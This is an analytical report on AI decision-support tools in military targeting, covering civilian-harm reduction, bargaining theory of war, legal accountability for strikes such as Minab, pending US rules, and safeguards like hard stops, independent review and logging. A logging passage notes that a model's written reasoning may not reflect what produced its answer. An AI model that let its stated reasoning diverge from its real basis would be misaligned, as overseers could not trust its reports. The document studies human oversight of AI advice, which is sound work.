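The case that AI could save civilians is based mainly on research into past mistakes. *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (Lewis and Ilachinski, 2022) draws on about 2,000 incidents from wars including those in Afghanistan, Iraq, Syria, Somalia and Yemen. Lewis and Ilachinski work at CNA, a research organisation that advises the American military. Lewis and colleagues had analysed many of the incidents for the military during the war in Afghanistan.

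In about half of the incidents in which American forces in Afghanistan killed civilians, the target itself was civilian, although the forces had assumed that civilians died because they were close to a genuine target. Precise weapons do not prevent deaths when the target is civilian, because the bomb hits what the crew meant to hit. When civilians died near a genuine target, the staff had usually not expected it. Deaths accepted in advance were therefore a smaller part of the problem in these American operations than in the invented example above.

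Lewis and Ilachinski match several common mistakes with software that could warn of them.

| What goes wrong | What software could do |
|---|---|
| A drone follows an enemy vehicle but switches to a civilian one without the crew noticing | Warn that the vehicle may not be the same one |
| The operator zooms in just before the strike and misses someone walking into the area | Watch the surrounding area and raise an alert |
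| People arrive after the staff has estimated civilian harm | Compare new images with the old ones and point out changes, such as extra cars |
| A crew using an infrared camera misses a red cross or red crescent | Recognise the symbol and warn the crew |

Australian forces have tested recognizing protected symbols with AI in field experiments, with useful results. The other functions were mostly proposals in 2022. CNA's *EMERGING TECHNOLOGIES AND CIVILIAN HARM MITIGATION* lists 12 ways civilians come to harm and says AI could at least partly reduce all of them. Lauren Spink of the Center for Civilians in Conflict, which campaigns for civilians, told Air & Space Forces Magazine (*Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*) that AI might help militaries improve their record on civilian harm, though humans should remain accountable.

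The possible reduction in civilian deaths is large but limited. Suppose half of all civilian deaths come from misidentified targets and software prevents half of those. Civilian deaths per strike would fall by a quarter, and a one-third increase in strikes would cancel the benefit. The increases in strikes in Somalia and in the size of Israel's target lists were much larger than that.

Armed forces have also reduced civilian harm without AI. In Afghanistan, the international force changed its orders after analysts found patterns in the incidents that harmed civilians, and civilian harm fell by 20 per cent within a year. Some changes increased the harm until somebody checked their effects. For example, soldiers stopped firing warning shots at checkpoints because a few shots had hit civilians, but they then had fewer ways to warn approaching drivers, and more civilians were harmed overall.

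Lewis told O'Connor that civilian deaths often resulted from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and that AI could speed up this kind of error if it simply copied existing military tasks. He also said that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, so they don't get them. Most of the demand so far has been for tools that find targets faster, although tools that detect children near those targets could use much the same computer vision.

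### Shorter wars or more bombing

Faster strikes could also save lives by ending a war sooner. In the invented example, AI triples the number of strikes but lowers civilian deaths per strike from 0.68 to 0.59. A 12-week campaign without AI, at 100 strikes a week, kills 816 civilians, while a three-week campaign with AI, at 300 strikes a week, kills 531. The campaign with AI kills fewer civilians as long as it lasts no more than four weeks.

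The Iran war does not support this hope. The rapid early strikes did not end the war quickly, although it might have lasted even longer at a slower pace.

Running out of targets can also be a reason to stop, and it was part of the reason Admiral Cooper advised a halt in July. Software that keeps finding new targets removes this reason, although a commander can still decide that they are not worth hitting.

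Using one system everywhere also carries a risk. Feldstein told O'Connor that design flaws can have outsized effects when software does so much of the work of turning intelligence into recommendations. An analyst who always mistakes water tankers for fuel trucks will mislead one team, but a model with the same fault could mislead every headquarters that uses it. Even if the average error rate were lower than before, the mistakes would come in clusters, and a staff might make dozens before noticing the pattern.

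### Machines fighting machines

One side can already fight a war almost without losses while civilians still die. NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days in 1999, long before Maven existed, and lost nobody in combat, but Human Rights Watch counted about 500 civilians killed by the bombing. Having machines do the fighting may therefore not end deaths in war, as some people hope it eventually will.

A war would kill nobody only if both sides sent only machines, kept them away from people, and accepted the result. The last condition is the hardest to meet. Suppose two countries fighting over a province send robots to battle in an empty desert, and one country loses all its robots. Its government still has soldiers, police and citizens with rifles. If it values the province more than the lives it expects to lose, it will go on fighting with people. The other country then has to threaten or kill people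 to take the province.

The idea is at least as old as the biblical story of David and Goliath. Goliath proposes to fight one Israelite, and the loser's people will serve the winner's. David kills him, but the Philistines run away instead of surrendering, and the Israelites chase and kill them.

Each side would also have reasons to attack people during the machine stage. The robots depend on factories, repair engineers and power stations, all located where people live or work. A country with worse machines would be especially tempted to avoid the desert. Iran could not match American air power, so it put pressure on shipping instead.

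### Forecasts good enough to prevent a war

Another hope is that AI will predict the outcome of a war so well that both sides settle without fighting. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), by the political scientist James Fearon, gives the standard account of why governments fail to reach such settlements. Fearon starts from the fact that war harms both sides, so there should usually be a settlement that both would prefer to fighting.

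Suppose the province that the government has lost to an invader is worth 100 points to each side. The government has a 70 per cent chance of winning a war, and losses from the fighting would equal 10 points for the government and 15 for the invader. War is then worth 60 points to the government (70 − 10) and 15 to the invader (30 − 15). The two could divide the province, or one could keep it and pay the other. Any settlement worth between 60 and 85 points to the government leaves both sides better off than a war.

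One reason they may fight anyway is that they disagree about who would win. If the invader thinks the government has only a 40 per cent chance, it expects war to be worth 45 points (60 − 15) and will give up at most 55. The government wants at least 60, so there is no deal. If both accepted a forecast of 55 per cent, the government would settle for 45 or more and the invader would give up as much as 70, so a deal would be possible. This cause of war would disappear if both sides believed the same good forecast.

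It is hard for two governments to agree on who would win a war, because each knows things about its own forces that the other does not, and each gains by seeming stronger than it is. A government can also lose an advantage by proving it has one. If it reveals that it can cross an undefended mountain pass, its enemy will defend the pass. Fearon gives the example of Japan before its 1904 war with Russia. Russian leaders underestimated Japan's forces, but Japan could not convincingly correct them without giving away information that would help Russia in the war. AI might widen such disagreements, because each side's software would have its own side's secret information but only estimates of the enemy's.

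A forecast also has to estimate how much each side is willing to suffer. No sensor can measure that, and governments have good reason to exaggerate it.

Even with better information, the two sides in a war cannot always make believable promises to keep a deal, which is known as the commitment problem. Suppose both sides know that the invader is building fortifications that will cut the government's chance of winning from 70 to 40 per cent in five years. Fighting now is worth 60 points to the government, but fighting then is worth only 30. The invader can offer a generous settlement today, but it can demand a new one once it is stronger. A perfect forecast makes this worse, because the government then knows exactly how much it will lose by waiting.

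The same problem arises when attacking first gives a large advantage. Suppose the government has a 70 per cent chance of winning if it strikes first but only 40 per cent if the invader does. Striking first is worth 60 points to the government and 45 to the invader. Together that is 105, but the province is worth only 100, so no division of it can give both sides as much as they expect from striking first. AI that helps a headquarters hit 1,000 targets in a day could increase this advantage, even if everyone's forecasts are correct.

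Iran and the United States seem to have had trouble committing to a deal. Iran Human Rights reports that officials from both sides announced a final agreement to end the war on 14 June, but American forces were bombing again in July. In September negotiators were discussing a phased deal, a common way to limit the risk that only one side does its part. Another possible explanation for the continued fighting is that each side misjudged the other.

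Fearon's remaining explanation for war is that some things are hard to divide, such as a holy site or control of a country. He doubts that this causes many wars by itself, because governments can usually offer something else in exchange. Where it does matter, the sides could learn from a forecast who would win and still have no way to divide what they disagree over.

Fearon's account also suggests that making war safer for one side's soldiers can make war more likely. Suppose the government puts its chance of winning at 70 per cent and the invader puts it at 50 per cent. With the original costs, the government wants at least 60 points and the invader will give up 65, so they can settle. If AI and long-range weapons then cut the government's expected cost from 10 points to 2, the government will want at least 68. The invader will still give up no more than 65, so the two sides go to war.

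## Who answers for the decision, and which safeguards work?

A commander who approves a strike is legally responsible for it, whether the recommendation came from an analyst or a program. In practice, a commander who sincerely believed an incorrect record is unlikely to be convicted of a war crime, and the strictest rules on military AI apply to weapons rather than to software that gives advice. The most useful safeguards seem to be routine checks, such as blocking strikes based on old database entries until someone has looked at a recent image. Researchers have tested some of these safeguards in hospitals and online experiments, but apparently not in a military headquarters that uses AI.

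### The duties before an attack

The law of armed conflict regulates attacks no matter how the attacker planned them. Its main rules on targeting are in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not joined the protocol, but lawyers widely regard the rules below as customary law, which binds every state. *When Intelligence Fails*, an article in Just Security, an American online journal of national security law, applies these rules to the Minab school strike.

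Under the rule of distinction, forces may attack only military objectives. A building qualifies if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". A former barracks that is now a school does not qualify. If there is doubt about whether a school is a military objective, the attacker must presume that it is civilian. The law sets no threshold for that doubt, so an officer can't settle the question from a confidence score of 0.8 alone.

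Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. The commander has to estimate both before the attack. An officer who believed that the Minab building was an empty naval store could have expected almost no civilian deaths, so the attack would have seemed proportionate.

An error in the record can therefore make both judgements wrong. This makes the duty to take precautions especially important for decision support. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, choose methods that limit civilian harm, and take constant care to spare civilians throughout the operation. This last duty matters if several missiles hit the same site. Investigators would need to know whether anyone checked the results of the first hit before the next missile arrived, or whether staff had programmed all the missiles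 in advance.

What is feasible depends on the time and resources available. A headquarters that plans to bomb a fixed building on a date it has chosen can check far more than a pilot under fire. Just Security finds years-old data on such a building hard to reconcile with the duty to do everything feasible, because public satellite images showed the school.

AI may also make more checks feasible, such as comparing every database entry with public maps. A commander who has software for this cannot easily argue that there was no time to do it.

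*Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) distinguishes two causes of time pressure. Sometimes the threat itself leaves little time, as when a missile will land in under 30 minutes. In other cases, superiors create the pressure by expecting staff to keep up with the software. A rushed check seems harder to excuse in the second case, because the commander could have slowed down.

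### A wrong record believed in good faith

Lawyers disagree about whether an attack breaks the rule of distinction when the attacker sincerely mistakes a school for a military building. Some hold that it does, because the target was civilian, and that the attacker's belief affects only how much blame they deserve. The American view is that a reasonable, good-faith belief satisfies the rule.

The best-known precedent concerns Lothar Rendulic, a German general who destroyed towns and homes in northern Norway during a retreat in 1944. He expected Soviet troops to follow, but they never came in force. An American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted him on that charge in 1948 because it judged his decision by how the situation had honestly appeared to him at the time.

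Rendulic was retreating and had limited information, whereas the planners of the Iran campaign chose their own start date. Even under the American view, a belief has to be reasonable, which is harder to argue if a quick check would have disproved it. Just Security also treats the failure to verify the target as a separate violation, so an honest belief about the target would not excuse it.

Just Security warns that a tool copying its classification from the main database could give an old error "a false aura of analytical confidence". A military lawyer who reviewed the target using the same classification would not have found the mistake either.

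Another disagreement concerns tools with a known error rate. Lavender reportedly misidentified about one person in ten. Amoroso and colleagues argue that by using it, Israel accepted that it would almost certainly attack people who were not lawful targets, and that this breached the rules on distinction and proportionality.

This seems too broad as a general principle. A campaign of 1,000 strikes with 99.5 per cent accuracy would also be almost certain to include mistakes, and the law judges attacks individually. But the error rate affects what precautions the law requires. A commander who knows that one name in ten is wrong can't treat a name's appearance on the list as verification, and needs other evidence about each person.

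### Who can be punished

According to Just Security, a war-crimes conviction for Minab is unlikely on the facts it had. The Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, generally requires intent and knowledge, and nobody who approved the target appeared to have known that the building was a school. The UN fact-finding mission, however, found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime through recklessness.

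They disagree partly about the legal standard. In the Galić case in 2003, the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that a wilful attack on civilians could include a reckless one. The Rome Statute usually requires more than recklessness. It also matters what warnings the commanders received. Just Security's analysis assumes that nobody had specifically warned them and does not address CNN's later report that they bypassed warnings about outdated intelligence. A commander who ignored a warning about this building would be much closer to recklessness than one who ignored a general notice about thousands of entries. Neither the United States nor Iran has joined the International Criminal Court, so a prosecution there is unlikely.

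Command responsibility makes commanders liable only for failing to prevent or punish their subordinates' crimes. A commander who personally approves an unlawful strike answers for that decision directly. The doctrine does not cover honest mistakes by staff or errors by a program, because an honest mistake is not a crime and a program cannot commit one.

Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, military commanders can be held responsible for a subordinate's crime if they "should have known" about it. Just Security writes that a commander must have known of the crime or consciously disregarded clear information about it, but that is the test for civilian superiors. The lower standard for military commanders would make little difference at Minab unless a subordinate had committed a crime.

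American military law offers a more realistic route, according to Just Security. Under Article 92 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice, prosecutors can charge a service member with dereliction of duty. They must show that the person had a duty, knew or should have known about it, and failed to perform it, either deliberately or through negligence. They don't have to prove that the person intended to hit a school.

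It is difficult to identify who should answer for the Minab strike because several people could have prevented it, including the managers of the database, the planners who used the entry and the commander who approved the target. Each may have done their own job in the usual way. Article 92 also would not normally apply to a civilian database manager or a software engineer, because it covers uniformed personnel.

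Rosen and Anderson-Samways propose naming one person in the chain of command as accountable for each engagement in which AI generated the target or recommended lethal force. This would help investigators. But it would be fair only if that person had the time, evidence and authority to refuse, because otherwise they would mainly have been chosen in advance to take the blame.

A state is responsible for what its forces do even if no court convicts anyone. It must also investigate credible allegations of war crimes, and Pentagon policy separately requires US forces to report and investigate possible violations.

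### Which rules cover advice

*DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons, requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed so that people can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It does not cover software that only advises.

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), does not specify whether the update should cover decision support. It mentions harm to civilians once, as something AI can help to minimise. The deadline passed in early September, but no updated text appears to be public.

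| Rule | Force | Does it cover decision support? |
|---|---|---|
| Law of armed conflict | Binding on states | Yes, through its rules on attacks |
| Directive 3000.09, 2023 version | Binding inside the Pentagon | No |
| Political Declaration on military AI (2023) | Voluntary | Yes |
| REAIM *Blueprint for Action* (2024) | Voluntary | Yes, as part of military AI in general |
| UN General Assembly resolutions on military AI | Not binding | Yes, in general terms |
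| UN talks on lethal autonomous weapons | No treaty so far | No |
| US Senate defence bill for 2027 | Draft | Yes, for AI used in targeting |
| US House defence bill for 2027 | Draft | Yes, including tools that influence decisions to use force |

The United States launched the Political Declaration, and more than 50 states have endorsed it. It explicitly covers decision-support systems and asks states, among other things, to train users to avoid automation bias, to make their methods auditable and to have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses. The 2024 blueprint from REAIM, a series of international summits on responsible military AI, says that humans remain responsible and accountable for the use of AI. Neither text has an enforcement mechanism.

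Allied policies use similarly broad language. According to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, NATO's principles call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care", while British doctrine refers to "context-appropriate human involvement". A headquarters could claim to meet either standard whether it gave reviewers 20 seconds or two hours.

The American defence bills go further. Liang's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the Senate version would require human supervision, ways to intervene, and records of the data and logic behind target selection. It would also ban AI from deciding to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) describes other requirements in the bill, such as training staff to question and override AI outputs and keeping a central record of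 failures.

Part of the Senate bill fits weapons better than software that gives advice. It defines human responsibility partly as the ability to "supervise, intervene in, or terminate the use of force by the system". Software that only produces a target list uses no force, so the officer reading the list has none to stop. The definition also covers whether operators understand the context and comply with the law, which is more relevant to advice, but it does not specify how much time or evidence they need.

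The House bill addresses AI advice more directly. It would make the Pentagon extend Directive 3000.09 to AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about using force. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* quotes Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, calling this a "big change". But the House bill leaves more of the details to the Pentagon.

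A separate bill from Senator Elissa Slotkin sets a standard that is easier to measure. The Pentagon could waive a ban on lethal autonomous weapons only after showing that their error rate was no higher than that of trained people doing similar work. If lawmakers applied the same standard to targeting tools, it would not account for the extra mistakes that come from making more strikes.

Just Security also notes that none of the Senate bills systematically requires an assessment of civilian harm specific to AI, or deals with the pace of operations. Both chambers must agree on a final text before it can become law. On 22 October, the Center for American Progress was still urging Congress to include strong safeguards (*Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*).

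### Is the existing law enough?

Supporters of new binding rules argue that existing rules are too general to counter the pressure to act quickly. Article 36, a British group that campaigns on weapons, says AI-led targeting has so far meant more attacks with very little human evaluation. It wants states to address such systems specifically and also to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons. Amoroso and colleagues would also prefer a treaty. They propose requiring that decision-makers be able to check the software's conclusions, make an informed judgement of its advice, and estimate the real effects of following it.

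But Amoroso and colleagues accept that existing law can be read as requiring meaningful human control. They also think a treaty is unlikely, given the rivalry between the United States and China and the recent withdrawals from the landmine treaty. Their second choice is to put the same requirements into national military manuals.

The case against new law is that existing duties do not depend on technology. An attacker who fails to verify a target breaks the same rule whether the bad information came from a map, an informant or a language model. Detailed rules may also become outdated quickly or suit only one kind of war. David Deptula, a retired American general, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that a targeting system built for counter-insurgency is unlikely to be useful against an opponent like China.

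A possible compromise is to broaden the definition of a weapon. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system. Tan's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) also favours updating the definitions over replacing them. A broader definition could bring targeting software under existing requirements for testing and legal review. It would need careful limits, because targeting software such as Maven also handles supply reports and budgets.

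Another general duty to verify targets would probably have added little at Minab, because under American doctrine staff should already keep target data current and not simply accept inherited classifications. A specific rule would have been more useful, such as one that bars anyone from approving a strike on a fixed site without examining an image from the last 90 days. The Pentagon could impose such a rule by order, without a treaty. But an order is easier to withdraw than a law, which is a good reason for Congress to legislate the main requirements.

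### When human approval adds nothing

Many of these rules rely on a person to approve each strike. In September, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep AI-enabled decisions under control, Oliverio reports. Approval improves decisions only if the reviewer is more likely to reject a bad recommendation than a good one.

Suppose a tool recommends 1,000 targets, of which 50 are wrong. One officer has no information beyond the recommendations and rejects 50 at random, which on average removes two or three wrong targets and more than 47 correct ones. Another officer compares each target with a recent image and also rejects 50, of which 40 are wrong. Both officers have rejected 5 per cent of the recommendations, but the first leaves about 47 wrong targets on the list and the second leaves ten.

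A headquarters therefore can't tell whether its reviews work just by counting rejections. It could test the reviewers by secretly adding a few targets that it knows to be wrong. Airport security services similarly insert images of fictitious weapons into luggage X-rays to see whether screeners notice. The targeting software would have to remove each false entry immediately after review, so that nobody could strike that target.

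An officer who doubts the software may still not act on those doubts. Amoroso and colleagues point out that officers may take the blame if they override the software and that turns out badly, but can blame the software if they follow it. They also quote an Israeli source who said targeting staff felt judged by how many targets they produced. If a headquarters rewards approvals and questions every rejection, more training in AI will do little to make reviews independent.

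A commander's approval can also come too late, because the commander can reject a proposed strike but won't see a safer option that the software left out. Just Security raises the same concern about bills that focus on the final decision.

Leaders do not always have more time for review. In Amoroso and colleagues' example, AI might detect a nuclear missile launch sooner than people would, but leaders would still have to verify such a consequential warning. If the software saves three minutes and the check takes five, they have less time to decide.

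### Eight safeguards

The table compares safeguards against different kinds of error. The time estimates are invented, for a headquarters that reviews 1,000 targets.

| Safeguard | What it should prevent | Cost in time | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording one's own view first | Starting from the machine's answer | 33 hours, at two minutes per target | Helped in an online experiment |
| Showing confidence and age of data | Mistaking guesses or old entries for current facts | Almost none | Mixed for confidence; little for age |
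| Hard stop on stale records | Strikes based on old information | 100 hours, if 200 entries each need half an hour | Effective in a hospital trial, with some harm |
| Independent verification | Errors that the database and software share | 500 hours, at half an hour per target | Weak in hospitals when checks were not independent |
| A second team arguing against the plan | Assumptions that nobody questions | Hours or days per plan | Some support from experiments and exercises |
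| Minimum review time | Approval within seconds | 83 hours, at five minutes per target | Little direct evidence |
| Logging | Errors that nobody can trace | Almost none before a strike | Useful for inquiries; effect on errors unclear |
| Assessment after strikes | Repeating the same mistake | None before a strike; hours to weeks afterwards | Encouraging results from Afghanistan |

One safeguard is to have the officer examine the evidence and write down a judgement before seeing the software's. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this and two other designs with 199 people who were choosing healthier ingredients for meals. Some had to answer before seeing the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and others saw it only if they asked. Together, these designs reduced reliance on wrong advice compared with showing a suggestion and an explanation straight away. Participants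 gave the poorest ratings to the designs that worked best, so headquarters staff might look for ways around them. Recording a judgement first is also impractical if the software finds the target, although an officer could still classify the building before seeing the software's label.

**Confidence and data age.** In an experiment by Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), people predicted strangers' incomes with help from a model. Showing the model's confidence helped them judge when to trust it, but did not by itself make their final decisions more accurate. One likely reason is that participants had little information that the model lacked. An intelligence analyst may have better outside information, so showing confidence might be more useful in a headquarters. The age of a record is easier to understand than a probability and takes almost no effort to show. But people can ignore a date, and commanders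 reportedly bypassed warnings about old intelligence before the Minab strike.

A **hard stop** prevents approval until staff meet a condition or a named senior officer overrides it. The best evidence comes from a hospital trial by Strom and colleagues (2010) with 1,981 clinicians. Clinicians who tried to prescribe two drugs that interact dangerously dropped the order 57 per cent of the time when they faced an almost complete block, compared with about 14 per cent in the control group. The researchers ended the trial early because the block had delayed treatment that four patients needed.

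A block on military targets could do similar harm if it delayed a strike on a missile launcher that was about to fire. It would make sense to apply the block to fixed sites and give urgent targets a separate procedure. The software should also measure an entry's age from the last new evidence rather than the last review. Staff had reviewed the Minab entry several times without correcting it, so a clock that restarted at each review might never have triggered the block.

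**Independent verification.** Westbrook and colleagues (2021) watched nurses give medicines in an Australian children's hospital that required a second nurse to check many doses. The nurses almost always did the check, but rarely independently, because the second nurse usually already knew the first one's answer. These checks did not reduce errors compared with a single nurse. For a targeting staff, this suggests hiding the proposed classification from the second analyst and supplying evidence from outside the database. Fully checking only the 200 oldest entries would cut the work from 500 hours to 100, but errors in newer entries may get through.

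A team that argues against a plan is better suited to reviewing campaigns than individual targets, because its work takes longer and addresses broader assumptions. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) found that people who sincerely disagreed stimulated more original thinking than people assigned to play devil's advocate. The team should therefore include officers who doubt the plan, not just a language model told to criticise it.

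The team also needs a commander who will accept its findings. In Millennium Challenge, an American exercise in 2002, the retired Marine general Paul Van Riper played an enemy in the Persian Gulf. He sent orders by motorcycle courier to avoid electronic surveillance and sank 16 American ships in a surprise attack. The organisers refloated the ships and later restricted what his side could do. His team had found a serious weakness, but the restrictions made the rest of the exercise a poorer test of the American plan.

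A minimum review time of five minutes per target would rule out 20-second approvals, but a reviewer with nothing else to check could spend most of that time waiting. The rule is more useful if the screen shows fresh images and other evidence during that time. It would also limit one officer to 144 approvals in a 12-hour shift, so a commander who wanted more would have to assign more reviewers.

**Logging.** A useful log records what the officer saw, how old the data was, which version of the model produced the advice, how long the review lasted and who overrode any warning. Rosen and Anderson-Samways also want to preserve the model's written reasoning. That may help investigators, but the stated reasons may not be the ones that produced the answer, so the original inputs are more reliable evidence. Logs have limited value if nobody outside the command can examine them. In November, *Questions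 for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) was still setting out what lawmakers should ask the Pentagon about its use of AI in targeting and its protections for civilians.

**Assessment after strikes.** There is some evidence from an actual war that this safeguard works. After the international force in Afghanistan tightened its orders in response to past incidents, it and its Afghan allies killed fewer civilians, although the UN's count of all civilian deaths in the war kept rising. Other changes in the fighting may explain part of the improvement. Assessment comes too late for the first victims, but it does not delay urgent strikes and can reveal a tool's real error rate. To measure that rate, staff have to examine a random sample of apparently successful strikes as well as those that led to complaints. Drone video can confirm that a missile hit the intended building without showing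 who was inside, so staff also need evidence from people on the ground.
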